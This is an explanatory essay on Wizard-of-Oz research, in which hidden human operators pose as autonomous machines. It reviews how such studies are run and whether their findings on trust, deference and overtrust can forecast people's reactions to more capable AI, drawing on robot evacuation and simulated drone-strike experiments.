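# Using hidden human operators to study how people will respond to more capable AI

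## How a hidden person stands in for a machine

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, participants believe a machine is autonomous while a hidden person controls some or all of what it does. The method developed around 1980, when researchers wanted to know how people would talk to programs that understood English, but nobody could yet write a good one. Researchers have since used it with robots, virtual characters and chatbots. *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Office Information Applications* (Kelley, 1984) reports the study that gave the method its name and shows the arrangement from both the participant's side and the hidden operator's.

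The participants included a Jesuit priest, a flight instructor and the owner of a clothing store, and most had little or no experience with computers. Each got a five-minute keyboard lesson and a two-page overview of CAL, the Calendar Access Language, a program for keeping appointments. They had to tell the computer, in ordinary English, about at least ten appointments in the coming two weeks. Kelley told them that he would be next door, "keeping more or less of an eye on the printout", and that they could call him on an intercom. Sometimes he called them with an invented problem, such as Bob Jones wanting to move his three o'clock appointment to Thursday. The participant typed the change, waited, and read the computer's reply.

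Kelley sat next door with his own terminal and a second one that copied the participant's screen keystroke by keystroke, so he could read a message before the participant had finished typing it. Everything that passed between participant and program went through his workspace first. In the earliest sessions, the program could manage a calendar database but could not process language at all, so Kelley interpreted the messages himself. If a participant locked the keyboard by typing in the wrong part of the screen, Kelley could quietly unlock it from his side. The "computer" occasionally made spelling mistakes, but Kelley found that no participant seriously questioned whether a machine was acting alone.

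Kelley was the hidden operator, whom most papers call the wizard, after the man behind the screen in L. Frank Baum's novel. His cover story, which is what he told participants about the machine and the session, was true but left out his own role. According to Green and Wei-Haas (1985), in *The Wizard of Oz*, the name probably came from a graduate seminar, where someone asked what would happen if a participant saw the experimenter, and Kelley answered that the same thing had happened to Dorothy. Kelley (2018) recalled in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)* that there was also a real curtain.

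### From typist to program

*Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud* (Pettersson and Wik, 2014) traces the practice of having people stand in for computers to a 1971 trial of an airline ticket machine, in which a human operator handled the exchange with the booking system. In 1975 a researcher named Malhotra had people type business questions in plain English to a supposedly perfect management system. He composed the answers himself from a database and his own knowledge, and few of the participants guessed that a person was replying.

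The best-known forerunner of Kelley's study came from IBM. In *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter*, Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz (1983) studied how people would write letters by speaking to a machine that turned speech into text, when speech recognition was still far from good enough. Participants dictated into a microphone, a skilled typist in another room typed what they said, and the words appeared one at a time on the participant's screen. Green and Wei-Haas report that saying "nuts" erased the last word and "nuts 5" erased the last five. Although the typist could have transcribed everything, software replaced any word outside a fixed dictionary with a string of Xs, because the researchers wanted to measure how much imperfection people would tolerate.

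Kelley had a different aim, which was to make himself unnecessary. He first interviewed 23 business professionals about their calendars, then wrote the database functions. He next ran fully simulated sessions and used what people typed to build a first, crude language processor. Fifteen more participants then used the program while he stepped in only where it failed. After each session he added that person's words and phrasings to the program's dictionaries. The first participant used 55 different words, all new to the program. The second used 40, of which 22 were new. After about ten one-hour sessions there was little left to add, and Kelley stopped intervening.

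The last step was to test the finished program on six new participants, with no hidden operator. It handled between 86 and 97 percent of their requests correctly, depending on what counts as a mistake. The higher figure counts only wrong appointments that stayed in the calendar, while the lower one also counts cases where the program was unsure, asked a question and then got it right. *Building a User-Derived Interface* (Good, Whiteside and colleagues, 1984) used the same approach on an electronic mail system, and the hidden operator did less of the work as the software improved.

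### Running a session

Besides presenting the machine as real, a cover story can limit what participants try to do and explain changes in the machine. *React to This (RTT)* (2025), an experiment with virtual characters whose movements came from a hidden person, told 20 adults that every character was autonomous and that none could hear or understand language. Participants therefore never tried to talk to the characters, so the operators never had to answer. To compare control interfaces for the operator of a talking robot, *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (2026) told each participant that a new system, with no memory of the earlier conversation, would run the robot next, and switched off the robot's projected face between rounds.

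The interface has to hide what is human about the operator. People type slowly, misspell things, and give different answers to the same question on different days. Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg (1993), in *Wizard of Oz Studies*, concluded that an operator who just sits and types will not keep up the illusion for more than a few exchanges. For a simulated travel agency selling Greek island holidays, they gave the operator about forty pages of prewritten text to select from menus and edit as needed before sending. Small technical faults can also spoil the illusion. When students at the University of Michigan simulated a home banking service on linked personal computers, the operator and customer sometimes typed at the same moment, and their letters interleaved into nonsense on both screens.

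Operators also need rules about what to do, and these can take surprisingly long to write. Dahlbäck and colleagues ran 20 to 40 pilot sessions for some applications before they were satisfied. Databases were fairly easy to simulate. Advice was much harder, because the operator struggled to give similar answers to similar questions, even from the same person. For a simulated wine adviser, the team let the operator fake a system crash and restart when they had no idea what to do. Researchers studying more capable AI are likely to face the same difficulty, because such AI gives advice far more often than it does simple database lookups.

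A study also has to settle what the operator can see and say. *Applying the Wizard-of-Oz Technique to Multimodal Human-Robot Dialogue* (Marge, Bonial and colleagues, 2017) sets this out unusually clearly because it splits the operator's job between two people. A participant gave spoken orders to a robot exploring a building somewhere else, and saw only a map, the robot's position, a chat window and the latest still picture the robot had sent. One hidden operator, the dialogue manager, listened to the orders. If an order was unclear or impossible, the dialogue manager typed a clarifying question to the participant, following written guidelines. Otherwise, the dialogue manager retyped the order in a restricted vocabulary for a second operator, the navigator, who drove the robot and could talk back only to the dialogue manager. The team expected to divide the work between two pieces of software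 in the same way.

The dialogue manager could also see the navigator's live video, which the participant could not. This made it easier to ask sensible questions, such as "which door?" when there were two, but it gave the simulated robot a person's ability to interpret a scene. Pettersson and Wik describe this as a general problem with the method, because operators often get information that the eventual system could not capture.

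The operator most often risks being discovered by responding too slowly. Green and Wei-Haas assigned whole messages to single function keys, and several of their student teams found that two operators answered faster than one when one of them looked up the codes. The Swedish travel agency sent "Wait..." immediately while the operator searched the menus. A partial replication of the IBM study, *Listening typewriter simulation studies* (1990), replaced the ordinary keyboard with a shorthand machine so that typing speed no longer limited the supposed speech recogniser. However, a slow reply does not always indicate a hidden person. Three of Kelley's last six participants complained that the program was too slow, although it was by then running without an operator.

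Most careful studies end by checking whether participants believed the machine was autonomous. The suspicion rate is the share who doubted it, and it should count only participants who could have been fooled. Dahlbäck and colleagues report two suspicious participants in a set of 60 dialogues, but half of those 60 people knew they were talking to a human. The rate is therefore 2 in 30, or about 7 percent, rather than 3 percent. The rate also depends on how researchers ask. The interview in *Users and Wizards in Conversations* includes a direct question about whether a human could have controlled any of the systems, and which parts. A direct question will catch doubts that people were too polite to volunteer, but it may also create new ones.

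At the end, the researchers debrief participants, explaining what they concealed and why. Participants in *Users and Wizards in Conversations* could meet the operator, and those in *React to This (RTT)* could change their minds about the use of their data. There is a separate literature on whether such steps make the deception morally acceptable.

### Who chooses the words

Wizard-of-Oz studies can differ greatly in how much the hidden person decides, and this determines what anyone can conclude from them.

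A scripted operator only triggers lines or actions that the researchers prepared in advance. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) used one to study whether people fall in with an AI's moral judgements. Participants believed that an AI was working through the same dilemmas as them, but a confederate, an assistant posing as part of the setting, was playing recorded messages in a robotic voice. The messages were one or two sentences each and came in a fixed order. One recommended an option because it would preserve more lives. Participants gave their own answer aloud after hearing the machine's, then wrote it down. Because everyone in each condition heard the same messages, the researchers could attribute a difference in answers between an AI that gave reasons and one that did not to the reasons. But they could not learn what would have happened if a participant had argued back.

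The confederate in that experiment chose nothing except perhaps the exact moment to press the button. A sham AI removes even that choice, because its outputs are fixed or random and no person chooses them during the session. This is useful for ruling out the quality of advice as the reason people follow it. If people follow random advice because they think it came from an AI, its quality cannot be the explanation. But a sham AI can't show how people respond to a machine that adapts to them, which is presumably much of what a more capable AI would do.

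An improvising operator composes responses freely during the session. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), a researcher watched the shared screens of 14 people as they explored a data dashboard and thought aloud, decided when to interrupt, and wrote to them over Zoom chat as their AI assistant. This is a good way to find out what people want from such an assistant and what annoys them, but a poor way to measure how well the interruptions work, because another researcher would have interrupted at other moments with other remarks. The team did not use it for that. Many studies fall between script and improvisation. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), the operators of a voice assistant for designers followed general guidelines with some latitude, and in one condition an outside expert ran the assistant and could respond freely.

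The human operator can also do very little of the work. Dow, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Eliza meets the Wizard-of-Oz*, ran a three-month gallery installation with two animated characters. In one version, the operators only typed out what visitors said, and algorithms did everything else. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), the language model GPT-4 wrote the messages of a simulated dead relative or friend, and the operator checked them and pasted them into the chat. The researchers had expected to rewrite the messages heavily but made only light edits. Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024), in *On LLM Wizards*, replaced the human operator with a language model playing a different or more advanced system.

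In open role play, people play the AI and every participant knows it. In an early case from 1993, Maulsby, Greenberg and Mander simulated Turvy, a software assistant that learns repetitive tasks from its user, by having a person speak in clipped, mechanical sentences. Designs like this can show how people reason about a machine with given abilities and what strategies they devise for dealing with it. Spontaneous reactions to a machine that people believe is real are harder to study this way, though how much harder is disputed.

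### Why hide the person at all

Dahlbäck and colleagues make the best-argued case for secrecy, which rests on the fact that people adjust their language to whoever they are talking to. Even four-year-olds do this, and adults speak differently to children and to foreigners. There is good reason to expect people to adjust to computers too. For example, people often phrase requests indirectly to be polite ("could you possibly tell me..."), but they may feel no need to be polite to a database. If so, a designer who studied conversations between people would build a component for understanding indirect requests that users never make. The team's own recordings showed that dialogues with a supposed computer had a simpler structure than dialogues between people.

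Telling participants the truth and asking them to talk as if to a machine would not work, the argument goes, because people talk differently to machines than to other people in ways they barely control and could not fake on request, such as how often they use pronouns. Studying an existing program does not solve the problem either, since users soon adapt to its limits and stop asking for what they would really like.

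Turvy's users don't fit this view well. They knew about the operator, but Pettersson and Wik report that they spoke more curtly to Turvy than to the experimenter helping them, and referred to Turvy and the person voicing it as two separate beings. People seem to make at least some of the adjustment even when they know a person is behind the machine. The study was small and covered one kind of task, so it doesn't settle the matter, but it suggests that researchers need to justify secrecy case by case.

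Dahlbäck and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants, like the hidden operator, were pretending. Someone pretending to book a Greek holiday will not compare hotels as carefully as someone spending money on one. They thought this did little harm to data on pronouns, but advised caution when studying people's goals and plans. Deciding whether to take a machine's advice is surely more like planning than like choosing a pronoun. The original defence of the method is therefore weakest for the behaviour that researchers on advanced AI most want to observe. Researchers studying trust have to give participants something real to lose, or explain why the lack of real stakes does not matter.

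### From building a system to forecasting reactions

As the hidden operator, Kelley stood in for code that he was about to write, and he then had six participants use the finished program to test whether it could do his job. *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* (2026) argues that replacing the operator was the whole point of the method, that the process is incomplete until this happens, and that robot research has largely forgotten it. Researchers now use people to supply abilities that are difficult or perhaps impossible to build, such as grasping what another person is thinking, without going on to replace them. Marge and colleagues are closer to the older practice, since they planned to use their recordings to train the software that would replace the dialogue manager.

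The change was under way by 1993, when Dahlbäck and colleagues gave their operators no instruction to imitate any particular limitation of computers, because nobody could say with much certainty what future systems would be able to do. Taken a little further, this approach makes the study a forecast of how people will behave towards a machine that nobody can yet build, rather than a step in building one. Such a forecast can be useful, since it may be too late to start studying people's reactions once the machine is in their homes. But researchers have to give up Kelley's final test, because no program will soon be ready to take the operator's place. They then need a separate argument for the forecast's prospective validity, meaning that the result will hold once the technology exists.

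Researchers also shift from measuring vocabulary and error rates to measuring attitudes and influence. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a machine when it might fail. Deference is following a machine's advice or instructions over one's own judgement. People may defer without much trust, for instance because they assume that somebody in charge approved the machine. Overtrust is relying on a machine more than its actual reliability warrants. This definition is hard to apply to a machine that does not exist, because the experimenter decides how reliable it is. Manipulation is influence that works through deception, pressure or exploiting a weakness instead of through good reasons. The recorded voice that recommended saving more lives at least offered a reason, but it would have been applying pressure if it had told participants that everyone before them had agreed with it and that they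 were holding up the session.

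## What must hold for the results to apply to future AI

Suppose that 100 people take advice from a machine run by a hidden operator, and 60 of them follow it. (The figures in this and later worked examples are invented.) The study measures how people today respond to a supposed AI that behaves as the operator does. A forecast from this result of how people in a later society will respond to a real AI can go wrong because participants did not believe the machine was an AI (failed belief), because the operator behaved differently from the AI that eventually arrives (wrong behaviour), or because society has changed in the meantime (changed context).

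Errors in a forecast can partly cancel out. Suppose a study using a hidden operator forecasts that 60 out of 100 people will follow a future AI's advice. If everyone in the study had believed the machine was autonomous, 65 would have followed the advice. If the real AI had also taken the operator's place, the number would have been 80, because its advice is better. Ten years later, after several well-publicised failures, the number is 55. The forecast is only 5 points too high, but this is luck, because disbelief and the operator's worse advice made it 20 points too low while the changed context made it 25 points too high. Correcting for disbelief alone would have given a forecast of 65, which is further from the truth.

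Researchers can check only some of these assumptions. They can ask participants what they believed and, where a working system exists, give it the same task they gave the operator. But they cannot recruit participants from the future society to which the results are meant to apply.

### Whether participants believed it

Participants may not believe the cover story. In *Questioning Wizard of Oz*, Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues (2022) had 29 people play the board game Connect 4 against a computer while a robot advised them. A hidden operator always ran the robot, but before the first game the robot told some participants that it was fully autonomous, told others that a human was controlling it, and told the rest nothing.

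Afterwards, 12 people thought the robot was autonomous, 9 thought a person controlled it, and 8 were unsure. What the robot had told them seemed to make little difference. Of the 9 who heard that it was autonomous, 4 believed this and 4 thought a person controlled it. Of the 11 who heard the truth, only 3 believed it.

If participants don't believe they are dealing with an AI, their disbelief distorts the results only if it changes their behaviour, and there is little evidence on this. In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues asked 33 people to imagine looking after a friend's house, where a robot called Pepper asked them to show identification, feed the cat, play Sudoku and dance. A hidden operator controlled Pepper throughout, but the researchers told 16 participants that it was autonomous. They told the other 17 that a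 person was controlling it and showed them the control room.

Thirteen of the 16 showed their identification, compared with 12 of the 17. None of the differences in compliance was statistically significant, although the people who heard that Pepper was autonomous rated it as more sincere. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points, so it does not show that belief is unimportant. Nasir's team did find some effects on behaviour. When the robot asked participants to prove that they were human, those who had heard that it was autonomous gave fuller answers than those who had heard about the operator. Those who had heard that it was autonomous also followed its advice less in the second game than people it had told nothing, and those who had heard about the operator followed it less than that same group in the third. Both differences were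 only just significant, in groups of 9 to 11 people. Participants' own beliefs also seemed to matter, since those who thought a person was in control followed the advice less than those who were unsure.

Researchers often want to exclude participants who suspected a human operator. Suppose that 25 of the 100 people in the earlier example did, and that 10 of those 25 (40 percent) followed the advice anyway. Then 50 of the 75 people who believed they were dealing with an AI followed it, or 66.7 percent.

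The 66.7 percent compliance rate among people who believed the illusion may not be the rate a perfect illusion would have produced, because believers may differ from doubters in other ways. For example, people who question cover stories may also question advice. If only the same 10 of the 25 doubters would have complied had they believed, the rate under full belief would be 60 percent, the same as the study's overall rate. The rate could be anywhere from 50 percent, if none of the doubters would have complied, to 75 percent, if all of them would have. The researchers cannot narrow that range without assuming something about the doubters.

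Leaving out doubters can do more damage when a study compares two versions of a machine. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but they may no longer be alike after researchers remove people from each. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) describes the general problem, which arises whenever researchers select participants by something the experiment could have affected. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) proves that the comparison can be biased even if researchers remove the same share of people from each group.

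Excluding suspicious participants can create a false effect. In an extreme hypothetical case, a blunt robot and a polite robot each advise 100 people, and 60 people follow each robot's advice. Each robot also makes 20 people suspicious, but the blunt robot's 20 all ignore the advice, while the polite robot's 20 all follow it. Without the suspicious participants, compliance is 60 out of 80 (75 percent) for the blunt robot and 40 out of 80 (50 percent) for the polite one. The researchers would report that bluntness raises compliance, although it has no effect.

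Aronow and colleagues found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had dropped people in this way. The error does not always favor the researchers' conclusion. When the team reran a well-known survey experiment on nuclear weapons and kept everyone in, the evidence for the original conclusion became stronger.

Excluding participants who doubt that the machine is real is harmless if researchers check for doubt before the treatment, or if the treatment cannot affect who passes the check. Wizard-of-Oz studies can seldom meet either condition, because participants become suspicious largely in response to the machine's behaviour. Researchers can still ask beforehand what participants think AI can do, and they can report the result for all participants before reporting it for those who believed the machine was real.

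People's later reports of what they believed are also uncertain evidence. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person what seemed to be painful electric shocks. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*. In 18 of 23 variations, people who fully believed that the shocks were painful gave milder ones on average than people who had doubts. Leaving out the doubters would therefore have lowered measured obedience, whereas it raised compliance in the example of the 100 advice-takers.

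Participants in Milgram's obedience experiments may have started doubting the shocks only after they had obeyed. According to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims*, recordings show that most obedient participants justified carrying on by saying they believed nobody was being harmed. Perhaps some had seen through the set-up, while others needed an excuse. Another reanalysis, which its authors describe in Scientific American, found that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed in the shocks. Someone who has just followed terrible advice from a supposed AI has a similar motive to say they knew all along that it was a person.

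### What an operator can imitate

Even if every participant believes they are talking to a machine, they are responding to the operator's behavior. Fraser and Gilbert (1991) reviewed the method for designers of talking computers in *Simulating speech systems*. Later researchers have judged such studies by three preconditions drawn from their work: a person must be able to imitate the future system, given human limitations; the researchers must be able to specify how the system will behave; and the imitation must be convincing. *Design by simulation*, a section of a 1997 handbook on spoken language systems, explains what each precondition requires in practice.

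The handbook's example of a human limitation is database work, which a person cannot do quickly enough to pass for a computer. An AI more capable than people seems to fail this precondition by definition, since a person who could do everything it does would be just as capable. But researchers can get round part of the problem by giving the operator the answers. In Nasir's study, the hidden operator got the robot's Connect 4 moves from a program that calculates the best one. The game has more than 4.5 trillion possible positions, but with the program a person with no special talent could give advice based on calculating further ahead than any human player can. Researchers who set a puzzle also know its answer, and can give it to the operator in advance.

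These tricks reproduce superior answers on a narrow task, but not abilities that nobody has, such as coming up with a better argument than any human would. This matters a lot for studies of persuasion, because AI has begun to persuade better than the people who would be playing it.

A specification of the future system is hard to follow, because the operator has to copy the system's mistakes as well as its successes. If the system will recognise 95 percent of the words it hears, the operator should fail at random on the other 5 percent, which the handbook calls "an almost impossible task". Imitation is even harder if the system will also adapt to each speaker and make fewer errors as a conversation goes on.

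Nobody can say what errors a future AI will make. People decide how far to trust a machine partly from the mistakes they see, and a human operator makes human ones, such as forgetting what was said earlier or slipping up when tired. An advanced AI might solve a hard problem and then get an easy one wrong with complete confidence. People might forgive this more readily than human slips, or much less readily.

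The handbook's solution is to alternate between simulating the system and specifying it. In the first round, the operator behaves more or less naturally. The researchers use the recordings to write a rough specification, restrict the operator to it and run the study again, repeating this until the simulation matches the planned system. Two or three rounds are usually enough. But this only works if somebody is building the system, because otherwise the researchers are only refining their own idea of it.

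In a review of 54 hidden-operator experiments with robots from 2001 to 2011, Riek found that 24 percent used the method in repeated rounds and under 4 percent measured the operator's errors. About 91 percent restricted what the operator could make the robot say or do, but only 11 percent restricted what the operator could understand. So in most of these experiments, the robot could say and do only a limited set of things but understood speech and context as well as a person does. People may find such a robot easier to deal with than a real one that misunderstands them. Nasir and colleagues cite a broader criticism, that researchers using this method study people interacting with each other through a robot and assume the results hold for people interacting with robots.

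The last precondition, that participants believe they are interacting with a computer, has changed most since 1991. The handbook tells researchers to disguise the operator's voice and limit the operator to knowledge a computer would be likely to have. Participants now have experience with chatbots that answer fluently on almost any subject, so a fluent reply no longer reveals that a human is answering.

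In a study of AI more capable than people, participants have to believe both that the machine is real and that it is more capable than they are, or than an expert is. Someone who takes it for an ordinary chatbot will respond to it as one. Researchers can tell participants that the machine outperforms doctors, but they may then be measuring the effect of that claim rather than of anything the machine does. They should at least ask participants how capable they thought the machine was, as well as whether they thought it was real.

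For a narrow task, researchers can often work around the human operator's limits convincingly. But they cannot know how a future AI will behave, so they have to assume a behaviour. Their results therefore show only how people today will respond if an AI behaves that way. This can still be useful, particularly to someone deciding whether to let an AI do so.

### The case for not waiting

Waiting for the real technology would avoid most of these problems, but Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) argue in *The Science Fiction Science Method* that waiting has its own drawback. They start from the Collingridge dilemma: people can shape a technology most easily when it is new, which is also when they know least about what it will do. By the time researchers began measuring the effects of social media, habits and institutions had already formed around it. In the 1990s, the makers of genetically modified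 food did not foresee how the public would react, and some of the resulting mistrust has lasted thirty years. Rahwan and his colleagues concede that nobody can show that earlier experiments would have changed this.

The proposal is to put present-day people in controlled simulations of a future technology and measure what they do. A written description is the cheapest simulation, and a purpose-built habitat for pretend Mars missions is among the most expensive. Simulations with hidden operators fall in between. In one example, experimenters watched through cameras and made a robot boss's decisions.

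An ordinary laboratory result tends to become less valid as society moves away from the conditions in which researchers obtained it. A result about a future technology applies to conditions that don't exist yet, so the hope is that it will become more valid as the technology arrives. Rahwan and colleagues see three threats to this prospective validity.

The results may not apply to future AI for three reasons. People today may be poor at behaving as future users would. Researchers may also depict the wrong technology. Twenty years ago, survey respondents said how they would feel about using nanotechnology to enhance their minds, but nanotechnology then developed in other directions. Finally, society may change, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

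Results may not apply to future AI if the study depicts the wrong technology (wrong behaviour), if society changes (changed context), or if participants struggle to imagine the machine they are asked about. A hidden operator mainly helps with the third threat, because participants can respond to a machine in front of them. This only works if they believe the machine is real, but relying on belief is probably better than relying on imagination, since researchers can ask participants what they believed. The method does not reduce the other two threats, and Rahwan and colleagues say the same of most of the techniques they review.

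To address those two threats, they recommend choosing topics carefully. The technology should be at level 4 or above on the readiness scale that NASA developed. At level 1, scientists have observed only the basic principles. At level 4 there is a small-scale prototype, and at level 9 the technology works in its intended setting. Its effects should also appear quickly enough for an experiment to capture. Researchers can study whether people accept parents choosing an embryo's traits, but they can't easily study the stigma that people with the rejected traits might face generations later. The effects should also be moderate in size, like those of credit cards or text messages rather than electricity.

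Advanced AI may well have effects as large as those of electricity. Rahwan and colleagues recommend studying it through narrower applications, such as self-driving cars or medical triage, and leaving the most ambitious, civilisation-changing scenarios alone. A hidden-operator study could test whether nurses follow an AI's instructions to see patients in a surprising order, but it could not show what happens to nursing after hospitals have relied on such systems for a generation, or how people would treat advice from an AI that had also transformed the economy they work in. Combining many narrow studies would not answer these questions either, because each changes one application and leaves the rest of society as it is.

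As a technology gets closer to being ready, it meets the criteria better, but researchers have less need for a hidden operator to imitate it. The method is probably most useful when a prototype exists but is still too slow, unreliable or dangerous to use with participants. In AI that period can be short. Rahwan and colleagues point out that experiments on cooperation between people and self-interested software seemed highly speculative until a few years ago, when chatbots and software agents became common.

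Rahwan and colleagues offer that research as one of two case studies. The other concerns self-driving cars, and includes an online experiment called the Moral Machine, which collected more than 40 million decisions about whom a car should save in an unavoidable accident. Both cases are good evidence that researchers can pick questions before they become important, and the work on cars informed policy recommendations and legislation. But Rahwan and colleagues don't compare a forecast with what people went on to do in either case, so the cases are much weaker evidence that such research makes accurate predictions.

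### If the imagined future never comes

*Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* is far less sympathetic to research on imagined machines. It argues that once a field assumes a robot future is coming, any scenario might be part of that future, and this alone seems to justify a study. For example, researchers have studied how waiter robots should behave, what customers prefer and how to personalise the service, but the waiter robots now in restaurants seem to owe very little to this work. Customers mostly try to get their food off the tray before the robot leaves, and the paper compares the robots to washing machines.

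Hidden operators make it easier to study reactions to abilities that robots lack, such as theory of mind (a grasp of what somebody else believes or wants), because the operators can supply those abilities themselves. A 2001 doctoral thesis laid foundations for giving robots theory of mind, but a quarter of a century later the field still puts more effort into measuring how people would react to such a robot than into building one. Kelley originally wanted the "OZ" in the method's name to stand for "Offline Zero" as well, a reference to an operator who was needed only until the software could run alone. Riek found that only about a quarter of robot experiments used repeated rounds, which suggests that most researchers had dropped the aim of replacing the operator with software, or never had it.

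The paper suggests asking whether the research would still contribute anything if the imagined future never arrived. Studies of existing robots pass this test, as do most technical advances and research that uses robots to learn about people, such as why they see intentions where there are none. Much hidden-operator research on AI could also pass by teaching us about people. For example, an experiment might show that people follow confident instructions from a machine they have just seen make a mistake, which would be useful to know even if AI made no further progress. A survey of which voice people would like their superintelligent adviser to have would fail the test.

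The criticism applies more to social robots than to AI in general. The paper notes that companies have repeatedly failed to build a market for social robots, whereas conversational AI already has one. But even if the general technology is certain to come, a particular scenario can be arbitrary, and a household oracle is as speculative an example as a robot waiter.

The paper also treats passing its test as necessary, which seems too strict. Research that matters only if a dangerous kind of AI appears can still be worth doing if such AI is reasonably likely and there would be little time to respond. Researchers then have to argue that the scenario is likely, for example by using the readiness scale. The two papers agree more on this point than they seem to, since Rahwan and colleagues also want to rule out most imaginable futures.

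### Why deference is better evidence than resistance

Researchers cannot eliminate the error that arises when an operator behaves differently from a future AI, but they can sometimes tell whether it makes their estimates too high or too low. An AI more capable than the operator would presumably give better advice, answer faster and argue more persuasively. If those qualities make people more likely to defer, and nothing else changes, people would defer to the AI at least as much as they deferred to the operator in the study.

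The share of people who follow a hidden operator's advice should be a minimum for the share who would follow a more capable AI. If 60 percent follow the operator, at least 60 percent should follow the AI, so a high share is some evidence that people will defer to more capable systems. A share of 10 percent gives little reassurance that people will resist them, because the figure for the AI could be anything from 10 to 100 percent.

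Resistance is better evidence of how people will respond to more capable AI when their reasons have nothing to do with the machine's ability. Fallahi and colleagues asked participants why they had or had not shown their identification to Pepper, a robot. Someone who thinks a robot has no business seeing it may well refuse a more capable robot too, but there is no reason to expect that of someone who refused because the robot seemed confused. An AI that was good enough at arguing could persuade even someone who had refused on principle.

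Predicting how much people will defer to future AI from how much they defer in today's studies can also fail, because it assumes that only capability changes. The public's experience with AI may change too. After a run of reported failures or frauds, people may check advice they would once have accepted, and a hospital may require a second signature before anyone acts on it. People could then defer less to an excellent system in ten years than they do to a mediocre imitation today. Familiarity could also make people defer more, as it does when they stop checking a tool that has always worked.

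People sometimes go along with a machine because it is weak. They may humour a clumsy robot because it seems harmless or because little is at stake. Fifteen of Fallahi's 33 participants danced when the robot Pepper invited them to, but a more intelligent robot would not necessarily have persuaded more of them. Participants may also be trusting the university, rather than the machine, to keep them from harm. They would not have that protection with an AI they met elsewhere, and they might know it.

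The human operator may be better than a future AI at some things. An operator who hears a participant hesitate can choose the right moment to reassure them, and a future AI might be worse at this even if it is far better at medicine. If the reassurance caused participants to defer, the study does not establish a minimum for how much people will defer to future AI.

Researchers can test some of these possibilities within a single study by raising the stakes, removing the operator's view of the participant, or warning half of the participants beforehand about the kinds of mistakes such machines make. If a two-minute warning removes most of the deference, the original figure is unlikely to hold in a society where such warnings are common.

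## Experiments on trust and obedience

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on trust in robots, which tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing how it handled an ordinary task. Some participants saw the robot make mistakes before the emergency began. According to Georgia Tech's own account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. They filled in a survey and read a magazine article there with the door closed, while artificial smoke filled the corridor and set off the alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was lit up in red and pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building, although the door they had come in by had exit signs over it.

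On the way to the meeting room, the robot had led some volunteers into the wrong room and driven round in a circle twice. For several others it had stopped moving, and an experimenter had told them it had broken down. All the volunteers still followed it in the fire, although the team had expected those who had seen it fail to ignore it. They began to question its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

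A hidden researcher controlled the robot. The wrong turns were planned, so the operator was presumably following a script more than improvising. The experiment mainly compared people the robot had guided well with people it had guided badly. The researchers suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that made mistakes.

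Schneier (2016), in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, wondered how the robot would rank against a man in a hazmat suit or an obviously panicky student. A group with a human guide would have helped to answer that and tested the team's explanation. Following the robot may also not have been a mistake. People in real fires sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the familiar entrance, which is one reason to want guide robots, and a robot that cannot find a meeting room might still know where the fire exit is. The clearest evidence of overtrust comes from the people who headed for the blocked room, rather than from everyone who used the back exit.

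### Random advice about missile strikes

Overtrust is easier to measure when the task has a right answer. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play the controller of an armed drone. Eight grey aerial photographs appeared for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times and never learned whether they had been right.

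The robot was a sham AI with no hidden operator. It turned towards the photographs as if looking at them, but it could not process images. A preset schedule made it disagree with the participant's first answer in half of the trials, and software picked its remarks from prepared phrases. The robot was usually wrong when it disagreed, because the schedule did not depend on whether the participant was right, and people's first answers were right 72 percent of the time in one experiment and 65 percent in the other.

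In the first experiment, 135 people sat with either a life-size humanoid robot or a projection of it. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases, compared with about 1 percent when it agreed. Their accuracy after a disagreement fell to 53.8 percent, barely better than guessing. The second experiment ran online with 423 people. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 67.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 41.3 percent, worse than guessing. The robot's body made little difference. People changed their answer in 67.9 percent of cases with the humanoid and 65.1 percent with a box-shaped machine that showed its answer in a text box.

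These figures are shares of decisions, although UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), reported them as "two-thirds of people". The figure would be the same if everyone gave way on two disagreements out of three or if two-thirds of people always gave way and the rest never did. In the second case, it would be worth finding out how the people who never gave way differ from the others.

Holbrook and colleagues attribute the reversals at least partly to trust in the robot's competence. People who rated it as more intelligent changed their answers more often. In the online experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 on average, and their own 2.85. This is reasonable evidence, but participants gave the ratings after the task. Someone who had changed their answer six times might have rated the robot as intelligent to make sense of having done so.

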